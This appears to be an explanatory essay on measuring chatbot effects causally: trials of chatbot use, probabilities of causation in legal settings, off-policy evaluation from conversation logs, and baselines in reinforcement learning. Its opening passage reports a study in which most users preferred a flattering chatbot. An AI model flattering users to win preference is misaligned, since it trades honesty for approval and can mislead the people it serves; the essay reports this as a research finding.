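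When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. A company that ran the same trial but measured only user preference would have concluded that flattery was an improvement.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about what researchers randomise. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. In the updated report, these assignments made no significant difference to psychosocial outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that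 nobody randomised the amount of use, so the link doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

Such a link can be misleading. Suppose that half of the participants are having a lonely month and would rate their loneliness at 7 out of 10 without the chatbot. They chat for 20 minutes a day, which brings the rating down to 6. The other half chat for only 5 minutes a day, which has no effect, and rate their loneliness at 3. The heavy users end up three points lonelier than the light users, even though the chatbot made them less lonely.

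The lack of a difference between the assigned groups is also limited evidence because, as Guingrich and Graziano note, the trial had no control group. If every version of the chatbot had made people slightly lonelier, comparing the versions would not have revealed it.

Researchers could estimate the effect of heavier use by randomising something that affects it, such as daily reminders. Suppose reminders raise average use from 10 to 15 minutes a day and average loneliness by 0.1 points. Dividing the change in loneliness by the change in use gives an estimate of 0.02 points per extra minute. The estimate is valid only if reminders affect loneliness through use alone, and it applies only to people whose use responds to reminders. It may be a poor guide to the effect on someone who already chats for four hours a day.

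Researchers who randomise access can avoid the problem by comparing everyone who was offered the AI with everyone who wasn't, however much they used it, as Cachia and colleagues did with Flourish. This comparison measures the effect of offering the app, which is what a college needs to know when deciding whether to pay for it. It understates the effect on students who use the app if many of those offered it never open it.

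### Harms that trials miss

The most concerning outputs are the hardest to assign ethically in an experiment. For example, researchers couldn't tell people with chest pain to rest just to see how many got worse. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Their later review found that such replies made up 0.09% of all messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. The trial therefore measured the effects of GPT-4o with a safeguard that ordinary users didn't have.

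The study by Luettgau and colleagues also left out the people clinicians worry about most. The most serious reported cases involve users in distress who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. For ethical reasons, the researchers studied a single conversation and did not recruit a clinical sample. They warn against applying their findings to more vulnerable people.

Even if vulnerable people had taken part, the trial would probably have been too small to detect rare serious harm. About 240 people in the hobby group and 1,950 in the advice groups completed the follow-up. If 7% of people get worse anyway, the difference between two groups of these sizes has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. A trial this size would more often than not miss an increase from 7% to 10%, which would mean that the advice harmed about one person in 33. Luettgau and colleagues did not formally calculate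 the sample size they needed. Akbulut and colleagues did, and aimed for 1,140 people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.30. However, that calculation concerns typical users, not rare disasters.

Rarer harms require much larger trials. Suppose one person in 10,000 suffers a crisis in a given month, and a chatbot doubles the risk. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If 100 million people used the chatbot, it would be causing 10,000 extra crises a month. Only a company with very many users could run such a trial, by randomising which version each user gets, and it would still need to find out what happened to users after they closed the app.

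Slow harms are no easier to detect, because the longest of these trials lasted six weeks. Li, Jiang and Liu describe a user who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted, and gets a sympathetic answer each time. Each answer may be acceptable by itself, but over a year the user becomes harder to reach. A three-week trial could at best detect the beginning of such a change, not whether it would continue or fade.

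Most of the outcomes are also self-reported. Comparing against a control group cancels errors that both groups make equally. If exaggeration raises the reported rate of following advice by ten percentage points in both groups, the difference between 75.6% and 59.5% is unaffected. But people who have confided a serious problem may feel more pressure to say they acted on the advice than people who discussed board games, in which case part of the difference is exaggeration.

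Models change faster than researchers can publish. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was 18 months old when their paper appeared. Findings about a behaviour such as flattery may last longer than findings about a product, since newer models can flatter users too. Researchers would need another trial to measure how strongly a newer model affects its users.

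## From group averages to a single user

Even a flawless trial with millions of users wouldn't show which users a reply had harmed, and it might not show whether the reply had harmed anyone. Richens and colleagues give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so a trial that recorded only survival would give the same result for both. But Treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by Treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the formula for counterfactual harm therefore gives 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

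| Share of all patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| live either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| live only if treated | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| live only if untreated | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| die either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The trial limits how many patients the treatment could kill. Patients who would survive only without treatment die when treated. Only 20% of treated patients die, so this group can't be more than 20% of all patients. The last column shows that a group that large is consistent with 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it, and Treatment 1 shows that the group could also be empty. From the trial alone, the share of patients who die because of the treatment could be anything from 0 to 20%.

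### The probability of necessity

Someone who has already come to harm needs a different number. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that an outcome which followed an output would not have occurred without it:

PN = P(no harm under the alternative | the output was given and harm followed)

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about back pain by recommending either stretching or rest. In a large randomised trial, 3 in 1,000 users who are told to stretch need surgery within a year, compared with 2 in 1,000 who are told to rest. Hassan was told to stretch, and he needed surgery. How likely is it that he would have avoided surgery if the chatbot had told him to rest?

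That depends on who the 2 in 1,000 people who need surgery after resting are. They may have failing discs and need surgery whatever they do, in which case they are also among the 3 in 1,000 who need it after stretching. The advice then caused only one of those three surgeries, and PN is 1/3. But rest may weaken some backs that stretching would have protected. The people who need surgery after resting could then be entirely different from those who need it after stretching, and PN would be 1.

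Tian and Pearl's general result covers any output whose assignment is as good as random. If the risk of harm is p₁ under the output and p₀ under the alternative, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

and no narrower range is possible without more data or assumptions. Ruth's risks of getting worse, 30% after "rest" and 20% after "urgent care", have the same ratio as Hassan's, and the two models of her chest pain lie at the two ends of the same range. Sometimes the bounds say nothing at all. For a patient who dies after Treatment 1 or Treatment 2, they run from 0 to 1, although the true PN is 0 for Treatment 1 and 1/2 for Treatment 2.

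### Why courts look for a doubled risk

Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein on the difference between regulators and courts. A regulator may ban a substance even if it is very unlikely to cause any harm, but a court needs a probability of "more than 50%". When the main evidence is a study of a population, the court has to get this probability from a comparison of risks, usually the relative risk (RR), which is p₁ divided by p₀. If exposure to a chemical doubles the risk of a disease, half of the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chemical caused any particular case is 1/2. In general, this reasoning gives a chance of 1 − 1/RR, which exceeds 50% only when RR exceeds 2.

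Courts have cited the 1994 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, for this threshold. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists cases that discuss the threshold, including *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which the court noted that epidemiological evidence must show a relative risk greater than 2 to be sufficient.

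The calculation assumes that exposure only ever adds cases. If exposure also prevents some, it must cause more cases than the net increase, so 1 − 1/RR is the bottom of Tian and Pearl's range for PN. Without confounding, a relative risk above 2 puts PN above 50%, but PN can also exceed 50% when the relative risk is lower. With a relative risk of 1.5, Hassan's PN could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. A court could reasonably hold that the trial alone doesn't prove his case, but it couldn't conclude from the trial that the advice probably wasn't to blame.

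Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a later edition of the manual, write that epidemiology mainly addresses whether something can cause a disease, not whether it did so in one person. Timing is one reason these questions differ. If stretching made users have every back operation five years earlier than they otherwise would have, a study that counted operations over a lifetime would find a relative risk of 1. The manual mentions faster onset as a case where the doubling rule is unreliable. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) objects that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. This would reveal a raised risk in the first year, but not whether Hassan would otherwise have had the operation later or not at all.

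### Narrowing the range

The range shrinks to a single number if we assume that the output never helps anyone. Everyone who would need surgery after resting would then also need it after stretching, and Hassan's PN would be exactly 1/3. The assumption is plausible when we compare a poison with no poison, but much less so when we compare two pieces of advice. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), which develops methods for estimating PN, warns that the assumption may fail in practice.

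*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proposes a weaker assumption for cases where outcomes depend partly on luck, which is that the output never lowers anyone's chance of harm. If the trial's two groups were the same size, the paper's formula lowers the top of Hassan's range only from 100% to about 99.9%. The change is small because surgery is so rare that someone who needed it through bad luck after stretching would almost certainly have avoided it by resting.

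Measuring other characteristics of the users can help more, and Kuroki (2012) derives the resulting narrower bounds in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. For example, half of the chatbot's users might have had back trouble before. Among them, 6 in 1,000 need surgery after being told to stretch and 2 in 1,000 after being told to rest. Among the others, nobody needs surgery after being told to stretch and 2 in 1,000 need it after being told to rest. The overall averages are still 3 and 2 in 1,000. But Hassan needed surgery after being told to stretch, so he must have had back trouble before. For people like him the relative risk is 3, so his PN is at least 2/3, which passes the courts' threshold that the evidence fell short of before. Anyone who had assumed that stretching never helps would have wrongly put his PN at 1/3, because stretching protects people without previous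 back trouble. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) finds that incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect each other can also tighten the bounds.

Data on people's own choices can be surprisingly informative when combined with a trial. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of a man who took a drug to relieve a symptom. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. The relative risk is only 1.14, so PN is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug. Among those who do, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 among those who don't.

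Combined with the trial results, the figures from outside the trial show that the drug caused every death among patients who chose it, even though those patients died less often than the ones who avoided it. In a group of 2,000 patients, 1,000 choose the drug and two of them die, while 1,000 avoid it and 28 of them die. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would die if nobody took the drug. The 28 deaths among patients who avoid it account for all of those, so none of the patients who choose the drug would have died without it. The drug must therefore have killed the two who did die, which makes PN 100%.

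Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived these numbers. The method also requires that the trial and the outside data describe the same population, and that people respond to the drug in the same way in both. Mueller and Pearl (2022) acknowledge in *Personalized Decision Making* that clinical experts rarely rely on this second assumption, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond. A chatbot developer might come closer to meeting these conditions by assigning replies at random to some users, letting the model choose as usual for the rest, and drawing both groups from the same pool.

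### Should decisions depend on these probabilities?

Mueller and Pearl argue that a patient should consider the chance that a treatment would save them and the chance that it would kill them, not just the difference between them. They describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with or without a drug. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, they argue, everyone would want it in the first case, but in the second case the risk would scare away people whose pain was bearable.

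In both cases a patient has a 10% chance of dying with the drug and a 10% chance without it, so it is hard to see why someone who cares only about surviving should distinguish them. Mueller and Pearl add that people have beliefs about themselves, and that someone whose cousin died after taking the drug might refuse it. But a cousin's death is evidence about the patient's own risk, which we could in principle estimate from the average effect among people with such relatives.

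The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn would keep the standard rule of treating patients if doing so improves the average outcome among people like them. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), they call the alternative "dangerously misguided", and Dawid calls it "utterly meaningless" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

In Mueller and Pearl's main example, a drug raises men's survival in a trial from 21% to 49%. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and the survival rate is 70% among both those who choose it and those who avoid it. The same accounting as in the lawsuit shows that the drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%, which Mueller and Pearl consider a serious cause for concern. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the data also show which men the drug endangers.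 All the men who would choose the drug would die without it, and all those who would avoid it would die with it. The drug therefore raises survival by 70 percentage points among the choosers and lowers it by 70 among the avoiders. A doctor needs only these two averages and the patient's answer to "Would you have taken it?" Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever trial and outside data can be combined, they reveal harm to individuals exactly when they reveal a harmful average effect among those who would choose the treatment or those who would avoid it.

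The two approaches still disagree when nobody can tell in advance whom a treatment would kill. Suppose a doctor has only Treatment 2, which saves 40 patients in 100 and kills 10. If the doctor gives a death it causes more than four times the weight of a death it prevents, the doctor withholds it, and 30 more patients in every 100 die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue more generally that under policies of this kind "more people will die". They add that nobody could check afterwards whether such a policy had spared the right people.

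There may be no fact about whom the treatment would kill. Suppose recovery depends on luck, and a treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 80%. If a patient's luck with the treatment is independent of their luck without it, 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5) would die if treated and recover if untreated, and 40% would do the reverse. These are the figures for Treatment 2, so a treatment that improves everyone's chances would count as killing one patient in ten. Watson and Beckers accept that their measure of harm includes such bad luck, and they point out that a penalty chosen without luck in mind would be stricter than intended.

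Sarvet and Stensrud also object that a range leaves too much to the analyst, who could reach different decisions by preparing for the worst case or by minimising regret. Watson and Beckers answer that the top of the range is often enough to decide. If a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, then at worst it saves 50 patients in 100 and kills 20. A doctor who counts a death caused by the treatment as less than 2.5 times as bad as a death it prevents can go ahead on the trial data alone. A doctor who counts it as three times as bad would need to know more.

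The sceptics have the better case when it comes to choosing between replies. A developer can compare average outcomes within every group of users it can identify, and any further penalty for harm makes users worse off on average. The penalty is easiest to defend as a way of choosing between options that do equally well, such as Treatments 1 and 2. Hassan's claim for compensation is different because the advice and the surgery have already happened. A court can't use a rule for choosing the best treatment to determine whether he would have needed the operation anyway, so it still has to estimate the probability of necessity, even if the range of possible values is wide.

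## Estimating the effects of other responses from logged conversations

Developers choosing between replies need to know their average outcomes, which they can sometimes estimate from existing logs instead of running a new trial. If a chatbot picks its replies partly at random, its logs can be used like data from an experiment. Off-policy estimation uses data gathered under one policy (a rule for which reply to give in each situation) to estimate how another policy would have performed, without having to deploy that other policy to users.

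### Reweighting the log

Suppose a chatbot randomly tells 90% of people who sleep badly to give up caffeine and the other 10% to spend less time in bed. Each user then marks the reply as helpful or unhelpful. Suppose also that in 1,000 logged conversations, 540 of the 900 users who got the caffeine advice (60%) and 40 of the 100 who got the bed advice (40%) marked their reply as helpful. The developer is considering a new policy that would give the caffeine advice 20% of the time and the bed advice 80%.

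Let x be the situation, a the reply, Y(a) the outcome of that reply, π₀ the logged policy and π the new one. The value of the new policy in situation x is

V(π) = Σ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | x], summed over the possible replies.

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

V(π) = Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × E[Y(a) | x].

This is now an average over the replies that the old policy gave, with each outcome multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. A log of n conversations can therefore supply an estimate:

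V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Statisticians call this the inverse-propensity estimator because each weight divides by the propensity, the probability that the old policy would give the reply it gave. Each caffeine conversation gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 2/9, and each bed conversation gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. The estimate is (540 × 2/9 + 40 × 8) / 1,000 = 0.44. The old policy scored 0.58, so users would find the new one less helpful.

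The method requires overlap, meaning the old policy must have had some chance of giving every reply the new one might give. If the new policy sometimes recommended melatonin and the old one never did, the logs would contain no outcomes of that recommendation to reweight. The record of the situation must also include everything that affected both the choice of reply and the outcome.

### Five estimates from one log

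Even when both conditions hold, the estimate depends heavily on a few people, because each user who got the bed advice counts as eight. If by chance 120 users had received it instead of 100, and 40% had still found it helpful, the estimate would have risen to 0.50. The table compares five estimators on both logs, for which the correct answer is 0.44.

| Estimator | 100 users get the bed advice | 120 users get it |
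|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Self-normalised | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Clipped at 4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Outcome model | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations. In the second log the weights add up to 1,156, so this removes most of the error. It also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

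Clipping caps the weights, here at 4. The estimate then varies about half as much between the two logs, but it is far too low in both. This is because the cap halves the influence of the reply that the new policy would usually give.

An outcome model predicts the rating from the situation and the reply, and the analyst averages its predictions over the new policy's replies. This estimate is stable because it uses no weights, but its accuracy depends on the predictions. The model in the table wrongly predicts that 60% of users would find each reply helpful. Such mistakes are most likely for replies that rarely appear in the log.

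The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and adds the weighted average of its errors. The model's prediction for the bed advice is 0.2 too high. In the first log, 100 conversations have a weight of 8, so the correction is −0.16 and the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.44. If the predictions had been right but the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged out to zero and the estimate would still have been right. The method offers no such guarantee when both are wrong. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to research on missing data and causal inference.

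The trade-off between bias and variance gets worse as outputs get longer. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) simulates a system that shows users ranked lists. With lists of 14 items and 8,000 records, the inverse-propensity estimator had a squared bias of 0.69 and a variance of 796. Assuming that users respond to each item separately reduced the variance to 0.006 but raised the squared bias to 18. The paper's doubly robust method, which learns how items affect one another, had a squared bias of 1.0 and a variance of 5.6.

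### Why free text is hard

When logged replies are used to estimate how a new model would perform, each reply is weighted by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences per token can produce extreme weights for long replies. If the new model gives each of a reply's 200 tokens a probability 1.05 times as high as the old model did, the reply gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 0.00004. The estimate can therefore depend almost entirely on one reply in the log.

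Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give the formula for whole conversations. The user's messages drop out of the ratio, because how someone responds to a given conversation doesn't depend on which policy produced it. But the ratios for the chatbot's turns multiply, so ten replies with a ratio of 3 each produce a weight of 59,049. (Training methods use similar ratios, which a later section covers.)

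Much of this variation doesn't matter to users. "Avoid coffee after noon" and "don't drink coffee in the afternoon" give the same advice but may have very different probabilities. The probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids probabilities by comparing what replies mean. It assumes that a developer has human ratings for some of an old model's replies and none for a new model's. A panel of small language models scores both sets of replies, and the human ratings show where it misjudged the old ones. The method then corrects the panel's average score for the new replies, giving more weight to mistakes on old replies that resemble them.

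To measure resemblance, an embedding model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. A technique called optimal transport finds the weights that make the old collection match the new one with the least total movement between them. The estimate is

V̂ = mean panel score of the new replies + Σ wᵢ × (human ratingᵢ − panel scoreᵢ).

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but the weights always add up to 1, so none can reach 17,000.

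Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, estimating how often people preferred a given model to its opponents. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site that collects such votes, the method's estimate for GPT-4 was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for inverse-propensity weighting. A single judge more than 40 times the size of any panel member, used without correction, was off by 15.3. The older estimators were at a disadvantage because the probabilities they needed were missing, so they had to use ratios estimated by a classifier. The new method's advantage was less certain on a second benchmark. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was off by 10.3 points and the doubly robust estimator by 12.5, but the new method's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across ten repetitions.

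The method assumes that the panel makes similar mistakes on similar texts. This is risky for medical advice, because "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" may have nearly the same embedding. The method also handles only single replies.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead trains a simulator on the log and runs the new policy inside it. This removes the ratios, but the estimate depends on how accurately the simulator responds to actions that are rare in the log.

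### A health coach with seven users

Researchers can also keep the ratios manageable by studying a few choices instead of the full text. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, logged 350 replies from an AI health coach to seven students, who rated 280 of them. Ozolcer and Bae reduced each reply to one of eight combinations of tool (web search, code, email or none) and style (concise or detailed).

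The researchers used a self-normalised estimator for objective signals, such as whether a tool worked, and a doubly robust estimator for satisfaction that corrected for unrated replies. They clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But the 95% intervals overlap, and always using a tool scored lower on both components before the researchers weighted them by users' health literacy.

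"Always" also seemed to greatly reduce satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had at most one member. The result is therefore weak evidence about such users, but a good reason to check subgroups in a larger study.

The coach had not recorded its probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with a model. For the choice of tool, the model's average calibration error was about 16 percentage points. An error of that size matters most for rare choices. If the coach had a 10% chance of using a tool and the model estimated 26%, the weight for a policy of always using that tool would be less than 4 instead of 10. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that this can bias the results.

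They also do not claim that their estimates capture long-term effects. Each estimate is for one reply, given the conversation so far. A coach that used tools from the start would have had different conversations, so it would later have replied in situations that the log may not contain.

### When distressed users get different answers

Suppose the sleep chatbot tells 80% of distressed users to see a doctor, but only 20% of other users. Half of its 1,000 users are distressed. Whether or not a reply includes this advice, 20% of distressed users find it helpful, compared with 60% of the others. In the log, 28% of users who were told to see a doctor found the reply helpful, compared with 52% of the rest, so the advice looks bad even though it made no difference.

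A user's distress can change what a chatbot writes. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers took conversations in which a chatbot had started to behave worryingly and rewrote the user's last message to be calmer. When they generated the reply again, the chatbot's behaviour changed.

Recorded probabilities solve the problem in the example. Dividing the counts of helpful replies by them gives 80/0.8 + 60/0.2 = 400, so 40% of all users would have found the doctor advice helpful. The same calculation gives 40% for the alternative. The analyst only needs to know how likely the chatbot was to give each reply, not which users were distressed.

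The confounding is harder to remove when users choose the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates it highly. They propose running each model again on the stored prompts and using a small randomised experiment to learn how users rate the replies. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these two sources are enough to estimate how users would rate each model, and that the log's only remaining use is to reduce the error of the estimate. In a test with simulated users of news summaries, adding 2,000 logged ratings improved the choice of model when there were 20 randomised ratings, but not when there were 200. The proof doesn't cover longer conversations, in which users' unobserved states keep influencing what the model writes.

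Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that developers log one reply that the chatbot could have given but didn't, along with how probable it was relative to the actual reply. To find out whether warm replies help, an analyst would look only at pairs with one warm reply and one cold one. Since chance decided which of the two the user saw, the user's distress can't bias the comparison, even if nobody measured it. The method takes one extra request to the model. The analyst has to leave out users to whom the model would almost always reply warmly, because the log rarely contains a cold reply to compare.

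The result is the effect of warm replies as that model writes them, and those replies may also be longer or contain fewer facts. Changing a text's warmth also changes its words, so *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) defines the effect over naturally generated texts. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that adjusting for the rest of the text can backfire, because an embedding of the full text also encodes the feature under study, which leaves the warm replies with no comparable cold ones. Masking the parts that reveal the feature reduces this problem.

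Even random assignment leaves some of this confounding when whole conversations are being studied. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, and the troll starts a fight. The experiment measures the effect of being assigned to a rude chatbot, but how rude the conversation becomes depends partly on the user.

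### How much hidden confounding would matter

Analysts who can't rule out hidden confounding can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. In the log discussed above, 100 of the 1,000 users got the bed advice, and 40 of those 100 found it helpful. Suppose the chatbot had also seen earlier chats that the log omits, so that a user's chance of getting the bed advice averaged 10% but could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Each of the 100 users then stands for between 5 and 20 of the 1,000.

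The share of all users who would have found the bed advice helpful is 20% if the 40 satisfied users stand for only 5 people each, and 70% if the 60 dissatisfied users do. By the same reasoning, the share for the caffeine advice is between 57% and 62%, so the analyst can't tell from the log which advice users prefer. But if the chance varied only between 7% and 14%, at most 57% would have liked the bed advice and at least 58% the caffeine advice, so the caffeine advice would still rank higher. Nothing in the log shows which range is right, so the analyst has to defend one on other grounds.

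### Updates and outages

Sometimes an outside event changes what users receive. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that asked several chatbots the same questions every day. When Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface, its chatbot's comments on presidential actions abruptly became almost three times as long. Mistral moved accounts in phases, so users it had not yet moved could have served as a control group if the order was unrelated to how they used the chatbot.

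Model updates are less useful as experiments when users choose when to switch or change their behaviour. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines 246 people who chose when to switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After switching, they varied their phrasing about as much as new users do, so comparing their ratings before and after the switch would mix the effect of the model with the effect of different prompts. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews across versions of the app Character AI but doesn't follow individuals, so a fall in ratings could simply reflect a change in who wrote reviews.

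Outages give users less choice about whether to use a chatbot. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell when ChatGPT was down. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares trading during 21 full outages with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. This controls for the time of day, but not for a burst of news that both overloads ChatGPT and makes people trade. Bans also limit users' choice, and *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) finds that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate when Italy banned ChatGPT. Like trials that withhold a chatbot, these studies can't isolate the effect of a particular reply.

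### Ratings and later outcomes

The studies of outages and the ban could measure real outcomes because markets record trades and forecasts. Chatbot logs usually contain ratings or clicks and seldom record what happened to the user afterwards. Suppose that 25% of the users who got the caffeine advice are sleeping better a month later, compared with 50% of those who got the bed advice. The new policy would then score 0.45 on sleep, against 0.275 for the old policy, even though it scores lower on ratings, 0.44 against 0.58. No estimator could detect the improvement in sleep from the ratings, however large the log.

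Early measures can also exaggerate a benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effects of AI coding tools through to released software. The tools greatly increased productivity on coding tasks but increased releases much less. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

A month later, a developer could ask a sample of the sleep chatbot's users how they are sleeping and apply the same estimators to their answers. Only one user in ten received the bed advice, so inviting everyone at the same rate would produce few answers from that group. The log shows who those users are, so the developer can invite them at a higher rate and adjust the weights to match. The developer would still have to correct for who replies, since people who are sleeping well again may ignore the message.

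## Baselines in reinforcement learning

Developers also compare outputs with a baseline when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt and receives a number, called the reward. A program may compute the reward by checking the answer to a mathematics problem, or a second model may predict how human raters would judge the answer. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Most methods first subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is usually an estimate of the model's average reward on that prompt, and the difference is called the answer's advantage. The advantage is in some ways a counterfactual comparison, but developers usually subtract a baseline to make training less noisy.

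### The policy gradient

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and R(x, y) the reward. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y), summed over all possible answers.

To increase J, a training algorithm needs its gradient, ∇J, which is the rate at which J changes with each of the model's parameters. No computer can sum over every possible answer. But the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

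∇J = E[R(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x)],

where E is the average over the model's own answers. The algorithm can therefore sample one answer and adjust the parameters to make it more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose the sleep chatbot recommends giving up caffeine half the time, for a reward of 10, and spending less time in bed the other half, for a reward of 11. Suppose also that the model's only parameter is the log odds of the bed advice. At even odds, increasing this parameter raises the log probability of the bed advice at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the caffeine advice at the same rate. If the chatbot samples the bed advice, the gradient estimate is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. If it samples the caffeine advice, the estimate is 10 × (−0.5) = −5. These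 average 0.25, which is the true gradient, but half of the updates make the better advice less likely. If we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, the estimate is 0.25 whichever reply the chatbot samples.

The subtraction is safe for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer, because the subtracted term averages zero:

E[b × ∇log π(y | x)] = b × Σ π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x) = b × Σ ∇π(y | x)

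= b × ∇Σ π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The baseline therefore affects only the variance. Subtracting 1,000 from both rewards in the example would give estimates of −494.5 and +495, which still average 0.25.

The usual baseline is the value function V(x), the model's expected reward on the prompt, which makes the advantage A(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x). *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou et al., 2026) points out that this is a heuristic. The baseline with the lowest variance also depends on the size of ∇log π for each answer, which takes a lot of compute to calculate.

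### Critic, group mean and leave-one-out mean

The exact value of V(x) is unknown, and training methods estimate it in different ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The critic is typically as large as the model, and Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that it roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no critic because it samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others.

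Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right the first and last time.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage over the group mean | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Group-mean advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |

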